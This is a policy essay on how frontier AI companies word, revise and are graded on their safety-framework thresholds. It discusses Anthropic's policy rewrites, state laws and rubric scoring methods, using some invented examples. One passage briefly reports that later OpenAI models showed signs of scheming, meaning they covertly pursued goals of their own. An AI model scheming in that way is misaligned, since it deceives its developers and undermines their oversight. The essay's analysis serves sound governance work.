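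One would expect this pattern from either a company that loosens its rules whenever they threaten to constrain it or a company that discovers the faults in a threshold only when a model gets close to it. The removal of the entry-level threshold fits both explanations. It freed Anthropic from a judgment it had called more subjective than it would like. But Anthropic had already promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, so part of the response remained. Version 3.0 also suggests that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds "may be sensible".

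Anthropic keeps a better record for its safety goals, which are separate from its thresholds. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves each former goal's original wording, target date and outcome. One goal was to build an internal method that found at least as many serious jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding them. The company reported completing this in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal concerned chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison used bounties on the safeguards for biological weapons. That may be a fair test, but readers can question it only because Anthropic kept the goal's original wording.

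Companies also need to record their verdicts on whether a threshold has been met. Two days after the November filing, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page that the company had met its AI research threshold. Anthropic had also removed an earlier sentence from the filing stating that none of its current models exceeded that threshold. Readers had to compare successive drafts of the prospectus to follow the change.

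Companies could make revisions much easier to judge by applying the old and new wording to the same models and publishing both results. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic could have stated whether its models met the April definition as well as the new one. If they met neither, the revision would have looked harmless. If they met only the old one, Anthropic would have had to explain why the models no longer counted as crossing the threshold.

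## Is vagueness a defect or a reasonable hedge?

A company that rewrites a threshold shortly before a model reaches it may be dodging a constraint or fixing a mistake. The same doubt applies to thresholds that were vague from the start, as most are. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frameworks typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. Critics call this a defect, while some in the industry argue that exact promises made too early can do more harm than good.

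### The case for precision

An exact threshold lets outsiders check what a company does. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) collects researchers' criticisms of existing frameworks, including that people can read loosely defined capability levels in different ways, so the levels may fail to trigger any safeguards. Checking in advance also matters more for AI than it did for older industries, which, as Stelling and colleagues point out, developed their safety practices by learning from accidents. The first accident involving an AI-enabled biological weapon could be irreversible, so outsiders need to find gaps in a company's plan before anyone has to rely on it.

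Precision also limits motivated reasoning. A company usually decides whether a model has crossed a threshold shortly before it hopes to release the model, when months of work and a lot of revenue depend on the answer. If the threshold is "significantly help", a committee under pressure can sincerely decide that the help wasn't significant. A precise threshold that the company set a year earlier, without knowing which model would cross it, leaves less room for this.

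Even the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, makes a version of this argument. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc without predefined thresholds. It adds that safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks can take a long time to prepare. Critics of the second version of Anthropic's policy had a similar worry when the company replaced a test score with a judgment by its executives.

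Exact wording also makes it obvious when a company weakens a commitment. For example, readers could see that Google DeepMind had removed the figure "e.g. 2x" from its AI research threshold. A company that writes only "substantially" can double the acceleration it tolerates without editing its framework.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments over the past two years, and that no external standard stopped them. Where those commitments were exact, outsiders had a clearer record of the change but no power to prevent it. California's fines might give outsiders some power, but they also give companies' lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

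### The case for flexibility

Holden Karnofsky makes the most detailed case for flexibility. He worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and led the rewrite in which Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. He is defending the rewrite, but he is also criticizing his earlier work, and he saw firsthand how the old policy affected decisions.

Karnofsky argued in February 2026 that it is hard to make good promises about a technology that changes this fast. A rigid commitment can keep a company from doing the wrong thing later, but if the company predicted the future badly, the commitment makes it harder to do the right thing. For example, Anthropic's policy heavily emphasized preventing theft of its models' weights, and he worries that this drew effort away from duller security work that would have protected against more kinds of attack. Changing the policy was also slow, taking a year from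 when he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025.

Pistillo wants frameworks to be more specific, but one of his examples supports Karnofsky's case. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, when GPT-4 was its latest public model. Later models showed signs of scheming (covertly pursuing goals of their own), which the framework did not cover. More exact thresholds for the dangers it did cover would not have helped.

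Karnofsky also argues that people who find a rule unreasonable tend to follow its letter and ignore its purpose. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the same trade-off in regulation, where specific rules are easier to enforce but encourage box-ticking.

Karnofsky also felt strong pressure inside Anthropic to conclude that its models fell short of the higher thresholds. Under the old policy, if a model crossed one, the company would have had to pause or slow down even if nobody else did. He thought doing so alone would badly damage the company and do the public little good. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions, but he worried about the pressure.

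Finally, the evidence can stay in what Karnofsky calls a "grey zone" for a long time, as it did after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. He expected that if a company paused in that situation, others would mostly see it as crying wolf.

Some of his own evidence favors precision, though. He thinks the old policy worked best when it pushed Anthropic to make its models hard to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. Staff in many departments knew about this goal and had to cooperate to reach it. The ASL-3 security goal had more mixed results, and employees disagreed about whether it covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards, and he thinks they were so daunting and abstract that the earlier urgency disappeared. He hopes the company's new safety roadmap will motivate people better, partly because its goals are more specific.

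Karnofsky objects mainly to targets that a company can't reach and to triggers that are too burdensome to act on. Vague wording solves neither problem. Describing a target loosely doesn't help a company reach it, although it may make it easier for the company to claim that it did.

### GovAI's mixed verdict

In GovAI's analysis of the rewrite, two researchers said they were rather negative about it at first and became more positive after studying it more closely. They thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they were less concerned than other critics because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

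In their view, Anthropic could honor the commitment, keep it but use the policy's escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option. Using the escape clause would have given the company a reason to argue that its model added little risk, even if it added a lot.

They still worried that other companies would weaken their frameworks without becoming more transparent in return, and that Anthropic would set its own goals and judge its own progress. They concluded that the success of the change depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how competitors react.

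This is a good defense of withdrawing a promise that a company doesn't expect to keep, but not of making vague promises. GovAI also suggested that Anthropic could have made more commitments that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability level. A company could state either commitment exactly without resolving any scientific question.

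### A moving line can still be exact

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) makes a separate argument against what it calls static standards. A company that sets its thresholds once and never adjusts them gains consistency, but it could fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards. The threat can also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

"Static" here refers to the baseline, not the wording. A company could promise to act if its model raises novices' success rate by 20 percentage points more than the best competing model does. That threshold is exact, but its baseline changes with every release. A promise to act if the model is "much more helpful" than the tools of 2023 has a fixed baseline but is vague. The Forum's argument is therefore a reason to adjust some thresholds, but not to word them vaguely.

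The Forum also warns that a moving line can let risk build up gradually, which it calls "risk creep". It suggests, as one approach, that developers keep their safeguards at least as strict as the current norm and share enough information for others to make the comparison. This would require developers to be fairly specific about what their safeguards achieve.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers face a similar choice when they draft laws. They can write a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, whose content is fixed in advance. Or they can write a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", and leave someone to decide afterward what was reasonable.

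In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to work out their content beforehand, while standards tend to cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later. People are also more likely to follow a rule when it costs them less to find out what it requires.

Suppose an exact threshold takes 100 days of staff time to write and 2 days to apply to each model, while a loose one takes 10 days to write and 15 to apply (invented figures). After seven models, the exact threshold has taken 114 days and the loose one 115, and the exact one takes less total time from then on. But if its test is no longer usable after four models and the company has to start again, the exact threshold takes 108 days for every four models. The loose one takes 70 days for the first four and 60 for every four after that.

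Tests of AI models go out of date quickly, so a loosely worded threshold has the advantage of not depending on a particular test. This advantage matters less if a company keeps its definition of significant help and replaces only the tests.

Vague thresholds also lack the independent judge that legal standards have. If a driver and the police disagree about what was reasonable, a court can decide, and other drivers can learn from the decision what to expect. A company that writes "significantly help" into a threshold interprets the phrase itself and applies it to its own model, often without publishing all of its evidence.

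Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how detailed a law is from when someone supplies the detail. A company that promises to define its safeguards before it trains a dangerous model is imprecise today, but if it keeps the promise, it will have an exact rule when it needs one. A company that promises "appropriate safeguards" and never elaborates will still have no exact rule at that point.

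### A misplaced line or a biased judge

A misplaced fixed threshold can do more damage than case-by-case judgment, but the reverse can be true when the judge is biased. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company will test 40 models. The weakest raises novices' chance of success by 1 percentage point, the next by 2, and so on up to 40. Any model above 20 points is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards does 10 units of harm to society, and putting safeguards on a harmless model does 1 unit.

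The company can set a threshold in advance or have an executive judge each model. The executive's estimates are 3 points too high half the time and 3 points too low the other half. A biased executive also lowers every estimate because a launch is at stake.

| How the company decides | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models given safeguards | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line at 26 points (6 too high) | 6 | 0 | 60 |
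| Line at 14 points (6 too low) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Unbiased executive | 1.5 | 1.5 | 16.5 |
| Executive who takes off 5 points | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| Executive who takes off 8 points | 8 | 0 | 80 |

A line set 6 points too high does worse than the executive who takes off 5 points and better than the one who takes off 8. For biases of this size, the line does better when its error is smaller than the executive's bias. Giving the company's test the same 3-point error as the executive wouldn't change the result for either line.

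The direction of the error matters even more. The line that is too low gives better results than even the unbiased executive, because false alarms do little harm in this example. It would lose that advantage if safeguarding a harmless model did more than about a third as much harm as missing a dangerous one. The harm is probably below that level if the safeguard is a filter that sometimes blocks a legitimate biology question. It could be well above that level if the safeguard is a pause that lets a careless competitor take the lead, which is what Anthropic fears.

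Outside changes can also reverse the ranking. If better tools lowered the danger point from 20 to 12, a line that was correctly set at 20 would miss 8 dangerous models, for a loss of 80. An executive who takes off 5 points but keeps up with the change would miss only 5.

But critics can see a public threshold and argue that it is in the wrong place. If they persuade the company to move it from 26 to 20 after half the models, and the models arrive in random order, the expected loss falls from 60 to 30. An executive's habit of rounding down is much harder to spot, so it could continue through all 40 models.

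The two errors are unlikely to be independent, because the company that employs the executive also sets the threshold. A company eager to release models may set it too high. That temptation should be weaker when no particular launch depends on the threshold, which is a good reason to set thresholds early.

### Does the pressure count against precision?

Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic seems to be a stronger argument against letting a company judge itself than against exact thresholds. Crossing a threshold is burdensome because of the response the company has promised, not because the wording is exact. Anthropic's higher thresholds weren't very exact anyway, and the company made the final decision about them.

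The table shows what a company could still do if it wanted to avoid an expensive verdict.

| Who decides | If the threshold is loose | If the threshold is exact |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Read the wording favorably | Test less thoroughly, or rewrite the threshold |
| An outside evaluator | Argue about what the wording means | Restrict the evaluator's access, or rewrite the threshold |

An exact threshold removes the easiest way for a company to give in to pressure for a convenient answer, which is to interpret a word like "significantly" in its own favor. Outsiders may never learn of that interpretation, but they can see when a threshold is rewritten. A company that judges itself could still get the answer it wants through weak testing, which is harder for outsiders to detect.

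In September 2026, OpenAI declared Astra Critical even though its framework called for a halt in development at that level. This suggests that companies can resist the pressure to avoid a rating that triggers a halt. But the commitment was loose enough for smaller-scale training to continue, so the rating may have restricted OpenAI less than it seemed, and the case doesn't settle whether vagueness is a defect or a reasonable hedge.

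In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its AI research threshold, nine months after dropping the pause commitment. This fits Karnofsky's expectation that companies can be more honest about risk when honesty has milder consequences for them. But a threshold also protects people less if the company has removed the response that crossing it would trigger.

Outside verdicts are hard to arrange. Karnofsky pointed out that reviewers would comment publicly on private information, so a company would have little chance to correct an unfair judgment. Many potential reviewers also have social ties to Anthropic's employees or might hope for their donations, and government agencies may not want to comment publicly on individual companies. GovAI replied that Anthropic could help suitable organizations develop by committing to work with them. These difficulties explain why companies still judge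 themselves, but don't make those judgments more reliable.

### What experts wanted from thresholds

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The researchers, from GovAI, the OECD and Oxford, ran the survey in September and October 2024. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part.

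| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how companies and others set thresholds | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof | 1.47 |
| AI companies may downplay risks to stay within thresholds | 1.44 |
| Accredited third parties should verify whether systems exceed thresholds | 1.28 |
| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.21 |
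| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Companies should pause if they exceed a capability threshold and lack adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
| Thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative | 0.62 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on release | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Of all 98 statements, respondents agreed most that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and least that companies should set them alone. They were much less sure that thresholds need numbers, and about a third neither agreed nor disagreed. These views are compatible because outsiders can verify some thresholds that contain no number, such as whether a model completes a named task without human help.

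In the survey, "future-proof" meant that thresholds should be updated frequently, although Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the term might be confusing. Under that definition, respondents wanted thresholds that are both easy to check and open to revision, which is some evidence that precision and flexibility are not opposites.

Respondents had no clear view on whether exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, mainly because methods of estimating risk are unreliable. They were more willing to support a pause when a model exceeds a capability threshold, which is easier to test.

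Private-sector respondents agreed less than others that the limits of testing make thresholds difficult (0.67 compared with 1.46). One might expect the opposite if companies wrote vaguely mainly because they distrusted their tests. The confidence interval for the gap is wide, from 0.29 to 1.28, and many of these respondents may not work for companies that build frontier models.

The survey did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, so it may have encouraged people to assume that they are. It also predates most current frameworks.

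### What uncertainty excuses

How much vagueness matters depends partly on what a framework is for. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between helping a company learn to manage risk and letting outsiders hold it to account. Loose wording may suit a company that is still experimenting, but it makes a regulator's job much harder. Stelling and colleagues find that current frameworks are better suited to learning than to accountability.

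Karnofsky also never saw a voluntary pause as a central goal of the original policies. He wanted them to push companies to develop safeguards, give lawmakers practices to build on, and help people agree about the risks. But Anthropic described its policy as a "public commitment", and readers can reasonably ask what would count as breaking it.

Uncertainty most clearly excuses a company for postponing the details of a safeguard. Researchers don't yet know how to keep very advanced models reliably under control, and in SaferAI's study the median company scores only 6% for its safeguards against losing control. Karnofsky believes that no AI company can currently secure itself against the best-resourced states. A company that published an exact standard for either problem might be claiming knowledge that nobody has. As with other deferrals, a company that postpones these details still needs to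 set a deadline and keep it.

One way to test a claim of uncertainty is to check whether another company has been specific. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score overall if it matched the top scorer on each criterion.

| Dimension | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
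| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

Uncertainty about AI doesn't easily explain the gap in governance, because banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board committees and internal audits, and some AI companies have described similar arrangements. In risk analysis and evaluation, which includes thresholds, even the combined best practices score only 28%. A lack of methods is a more plausible explanation there, although the companies may also all be reluctant to commit themselves. One company's promise isn't always evidence that another could realistically make the same one. Companies outside the leading five have the highest score on 24 of the 65 criteria, perhaps because they face less pressure to carry out what they promise.

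Uncertainty is a weaker excuse for undefined words. A company may not know whether serious danger begins when a model doubles a novice's chance of success or triples it, but it can still say it will treat a doubling as "significant" until it learns more. Only the company can say what it currently means by the word, though outsiders can help it work out where the line should be.

Scientific uncertainty is a weak excuse for writing "may" where "will" was possible. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain circumstances. By August it had changed this to "may notify", although contacting the police doesn't depend on any unsolved scientific problem. Discretion is easier to justify for more drastic responses. Shutting down a widely used system could harm people, so a company might not want to promise a shutdown in every case. But it could promise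 to respond within a set time and list the exceptions.

Companies that tie their safeguards to those of competitors are mostly responding to competition, not uncertainty. Even if that is justified, they can still say what a competitor would have to do, what evidence of it they would need and how far they would lower their own safeguards. OpenAI's conditions for relaxing its safeguards partly do this. In the version of Google DeepMind's framework that the Frontier Model Forum quoted in June 2025, the company wrote only that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

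## How can a rubric reward precision without punishing honest uncertainty?

A company that publishes an exact threshold earns a better grade, but it also gives regulators something definite to enforce. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but reply that frameworks are supposed to provide this kind of accountability. That is a fair answer, but a company's lawyers may still prefer vaguer wording, even if it lowers the grade. A rubric has to reward exact wording enough to justify the legal risk, without pushing companies to invent figures that nobody can support.

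### What the law requires of thresholds

California's SB 53 places its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each company must describe how it "approaches" defining and assessing its thresholds, and must comply with its own framework. A vague threshold can satisfy the requirement to describe and makes the framework easier to comply with. An analysis from the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

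The law only partly protects honest mistakes. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. That exception doesn't extend to the duty to comply, so a company that misses an exact deadline in good faith may still have broken the law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and closely follows California's law. Its amendments (New York State Assembly, 2026) go slightly further by requiring a company to describe "in detail" how it handles its thresholds. A company could still meet this requirement with a detailed account of how a committee reaches its judgment. But an office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act, and could presumably use them to specify how much detail is enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls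 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that both state laws could conflict with federal efforts to limit state AI regulation, so the duties may not last.

The amendments also cut New York's maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The limit is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while California's is $1 million per violation. Suppose a company promises to test its models every three months and finishes late four times. If each delay counts as a violation, it could owe up to $4 million in California and $10 million in New York, although New York's penalties depend on severity and a three-day delay should cost far less. A company that had promised to test "regularly" would risk almost nothing. Even so, $1 million is less than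 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company with these duties, so bad publicity and legal costs probably matter more than the fine.

Both states' definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A competitor's model release therefore doesn't change the legal baseline, though it might change Amazon's.

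The EU's Code of Practice is the only one of the three texts that calls for measurable risk tiers. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those that sign give their frameworks to the EU AI Office. The office may therefore hold exact tiers that outside graders never see.

### Have frameworks changed in response?

Companies have started writing compliance documents separate from their voluntary safety policies. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, a few months after California enacted SB 53, and OpenAI later designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under that law. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead of the compliance document because it was more comprehensive. That was sensible, but a company graded this way could earn marks for exact wording in a voluntary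 policy while leaving that wording out of the document that regulators enforce.

The separate document may have an innocent explanation, since it is a simple way to cover the ten subjects that SB 53 requires in a framework. A rubric doesn't need to address the motive. It could record which thresholds appear in the enforceable document and reserve full marks for those.

There is little evidence that SB 53 has made thresholds vaguer. xAI dropped its draft thresholds in August 2025, and Google DeepMind removed its multiplier on September 22, a week before the bill became law. The bill had been before the legislature since January, so the companies could have acted in anticipation, but that is speculation. The EU's requirement hasn't obviously affected public thresholds either, since the Future of Life Institute still found them "rarely quantitative" in July 2026.

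### What the peer ceiling measures

A company that matched the top scorer on every criterion would score 51% overall, which Stelling and colleagues call the peer ceiling. The median score is 18%. The peer ceiling is 75% for governance but only 28% for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes thresholds. They suggest that governance may have an adoption problem, because good practices exist but companies don't use them, while risk analysis may have an innovation problem, because the methods may not exist yet.

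The 28% appears to be a mistake. It equals OpenAI's score for risk analysis, so it would be correct only if no company beat OpenAI on any criterion. Meta described its risk tolerance better, and G42 described a security target much better. The appendix gives ceilings of 23% for setting a risk tolerance and 48% for putting it into operation. With the published weights, the combined ceiling is about 39% (0.35 × 23% + 0.65 × 48%). The same method reproduces the published ceilings for risk identification and risk treatment.

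Risk analysis still has the lowest ceiling after this correction, but the gap between the ceiling and the median grows from 11 to 22 points. Companies could therefore improve their thresholds more by copying one another than the published figure implies.

Separating words from numbers shows more clearly where methods may be missing.

| What the framework specifies | Highest score for a description in words | Highest score for numbers |
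|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | 75% | 0% |
| Capability thresholds and other risk indicators | 50% | 25% |
| Security target | 90% | 50% |
| Target for misuse safeguards | 75% | 10% |
| Simple average | 73% | 21% |

The average score for describing thresholds in words is close to the governance ceiling, so a company that can't describe its thresholds clearly is mostly failing to adopt what others already do. A lack of methods more plausibly explains missing numbers than it explains unclear descriptions.

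A low top score doesn't prove that a problem is unsolved. All twelve companies score 0% on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, even though making that promise requires no scientific advance. The 0% for a numerical risk tolerance is also ambiguous, because any board could choose a number, but there may be no known way to show that a model's risk stays below it.

The ceiling also leaves out practices that companies have abandoned. No current framework scores above 10% for looking for unknown risks, yet an earlier OpenAI framework had a "dedicated workstream" for this. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework had cyber thresholds with quantitative benchmarks, and the third version dropped them. Graders could use the best wording any company has ever published as their reference point, so that companies couldn't lower the standard by weakening their frameworks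 together.

Ziosi and colleagues sort open problems in AI risk management into those that lack scientific consensus, those that conflict with established risk management, and those where people know what to do but do it badly. A grader could sort the gaps in a framework the same way. Nobody has established how many percentage points of uplift make a model dangerous, so a company deserves some credit for a good plan to find out. It deserves no credit for leaving the date off a baseline, because that is only poor drafting.

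### Partial credit for a dated promise

Stelling and colleagues already give credit for some deferrals. One criterion covers plans for showing that an advanced model won't cause harm by its own actions. For full marks, a company must acknowledge that its current methods fall short, state the capability level at which it will need better ones, and set technical milestones with estimated dates. The criterion is worth only 1.5% of the total score, and no company earns more than 25% on it. But the same approach would work for thresholds, perhaps on a scale like this one.

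| What the company has done | Credit |
|---|---|
| Promised to define the threshold, with no date | 10% |
| Given a date, a named owner and a rule to follow in the meantime | 50% until the date |
| Published the threshold on time | Up to 100%, depending on its quality |
| Missed the date | 10% |

A missed deadline earns the same credit as an undated promise, so a company never loses marks for setting a deadline. A harsher deduction would encourage companies to leave dates out, especially when a regulator might also fine them for being late. The grader should count only the original date, so that a company can't keep receiving 50% credit indefinitely by extending its deadline.

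The owner matters because gaps can appear when a company doesn't clearly assign responsibilities, as *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* points out. The interim rule matters because a model can arrive before the date, as Astra did when it reached Critical before OpenAI had updated its framework. A company could promise that, until it defines a threshold, it will assume that any model notably more capable than the last one it cleared has crossed that threshold.

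### Margins and outer limits

A safety margin lets a company be exact about what it will do without claiming to know where the danger starts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's best estimate is that a model becomes dangerous when it raises novices' success rate by 20 percentage points, but the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 30. If the company sets its threshold at 12, outsiders can check it, and the company hasn't pretended to be certain. A less confident company would need a wider margin and would give up some commercial freedom, but it wouldn't lose marks for admitting its uncertainty.

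A company could game this by claiming a narrow range, which would justify a small margin. Graders should therefore give credit only if the company has evidence for its range. Similarly, when Stelling and colleagues credit margins for improvements made after testing, they want the size of the margin to reflect how quickly such improvements have come in the past. A wider margin isn't always better. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* cautions that measures like these have costs, which may be out of proportion to the risk they remove.

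Another option is a fixed outer limit with room for judgment below it. The same company could promise never to release a model above 30 points without stronger safeguards. Between 12 and 30, a named official would decide what to do and publish the reasons. This would let the company commit to a precise limit where it is confident and admit uncertainty about lower scores. Only exceeding the outer limit without those safeguards would be an obvious legal breach, so the company's lawyers would have less to worry about. California and New York both allow thresholds with several tiers. The EU Code requires a measurable tier that no model has reached, and that tier could serve as the outer limit.

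A company could exploit this design by setting the limit so high that no model ever reaches it and using its judgment for everything else. A grader could check how many of the company's recent models fell in the discretionary range. If they all did, the limit has not yet constrained anything and should earn little credit.

### Credit for a revision log

Companies also need to be able to correct a threshold without losing credit for having been exact. Under both state laws, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A published reason is now the legal minimum in California, so a rubric shouldn't give much credit for one. It should give more credit to a company that keeps the old wording next to the new and states how its current models fare under each.

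The 30-day allowance could let a company loosen a threshold, release a model and explain the change afterwards. To earn full credit, a company should have to explain the change before its next release. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* says that companies should ideally state in advance the conditions under which their framework is valid and the points at which they must update it before continuing.

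Graders should not automatically deduct marks when a company loosens a threshold. If they did, a company would do best to start with an undemanding threshold that it would never have to loosen. When the log contains good evidence that the old threshold was in the wrong place, the grader should score the new one on its merits.

### Can an audit replace precision?

On some criteria, Stelling and colleagues let third-party verification make up for weak public commitments. For security measures, for example, a company gets either its score for describing the measures and proving that they work or its score for having a third party verify them, whichever is higher. This changed no company's result, because none scored above 25% for third-party verification, and those that scored above zero on it scored higher for description and proof.

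The substitution makes sense only if the audit examines the company's judgments as well as its procedures. Anthropic scores 75% for external audits, but limits its compliance reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor can confirm that a committee met, wrote a report and sent it to the chief executive, but if the threshold is "significantly help", the auditor has no standard for deciding whether the committee was right.

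An audit is a better substitute when a company has an exact threshold it can't safely publish. California and New York both allow redactions to protect public safety, cybersecurity or trade secrets, if the company describes what it removed, gives a reason and keeps the full text for five years. A rubric could give most of the credit for such a threshold if an independent auditor has seen it, applied it to a model and published the result.

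### Adding scores or multiplying them

Most rubrics add scores together, usually as a weighted average, so a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* advises against a single overall grade because it loses too much detail, but acknowledges that readers may work one out anyway. The paper therefore suggests a formula that multiplies its three categories, which are how well the framework would control risk, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can check:

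(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

The paper describes a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for the other five criteria. If an A is worth five points and an F none, the framework's average is 71% of the maximum score. But credibility and robustness are the only two criteria under effectiveness, so that category scores zero, and multiplying the category scores gives zero overall. This result fits better with the paper's statement that such a framework "would not be praiseworthy".

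The weights in this formula don't affect the ranking, because doubling one doubles every framework's total. To make effectiveness count for more, a grader would have to raise it to a power, for example by squaring it.

Suppose a grader is scoring two frameworks, one exact and one candid. In the exact one, the company sets a cut-off on a multiple-choice test and firmly promises safeguards for any model that scores above it, but the test has little to do with the danger. In the candid one, the company uses looser wording but describes the right danger, admits what it doesn't know and makes a reasonable promise about safeguards. The grader gives each framework separate scores for precision, for aim (how well the threshold tracks the danger) and for the promised response.

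The "multiplying" column shows the cube root of the product, which keeps the results on the same scale. The "capping" column shows an ordinary average in which precision can't count for more than aim.

| Framework | Precision | Aim | Response | Adding | Multiplying | Capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 95 | 10 | 90 | 65 | 44 | 37 |
| Candid | 40 | 60 | 60 | 53 | 52 | 53 |
| Candid, after inserting an arbitrary number | 90 | 20 | 60 | 57 | 48 | 33 |
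| Exact, after a persuasive paragraph about its test | 95 | 25 | 90 | 70 | 60 | 47 |

Adding the scores ranks the exact framework above the candid one, and multiplying them reverses the order. Adding is also easy to game. If the candid company replaces its description with an arbitrary cut-off, its threshold gets worse at detecting danger, but its total rises from 53 to 57. Multiplying would lower its score.

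But multiplying also has a weakness, because the total depends so heavily on the lowest score. If the exact company persuaded the grader to raise its score for aim from 10 to 25, a single step on the scale that Stelling and colleagues use, its total would rise from 44 to 60 and it would overtake the candid company without changing its test. With adding, the same step would raise its total by only five points. With multiplying, a score of about 17 for aim would be enough to put the exact company ahead.

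Multiplying scores would also be a poor way to combine a long list of criteria. Every company in the study by Stelling and colleagues scores 0% on at least one of the 65 criteria, so every total would be zero. Multiplying would especially penalize a company that admits it has no answer yet to one problem. Graders who want to multiply should use a few broad categories and set a minimum score above zero.

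Capping does better than either method here. An arbitrary number lowers the candid company's score, and the persuasive paragraph doesn't put the exact company ahead, because that would take an aim score above 35. This is one example with invented scores, but it illustrates the principle that a company shouldn't earn credit for measuring the wrong thing precisely.

Capping requires graders to judge how well a threshold is aimed, which they often can't do from the framework alone. They could base that score on whether the company has checked its test against something more realistic, such as a trial with human participants. A company would get almost no credit for asserting that its test is relevant, some for a dated plan to check it, and the most for publishing the results, even if they led it to replace the test.
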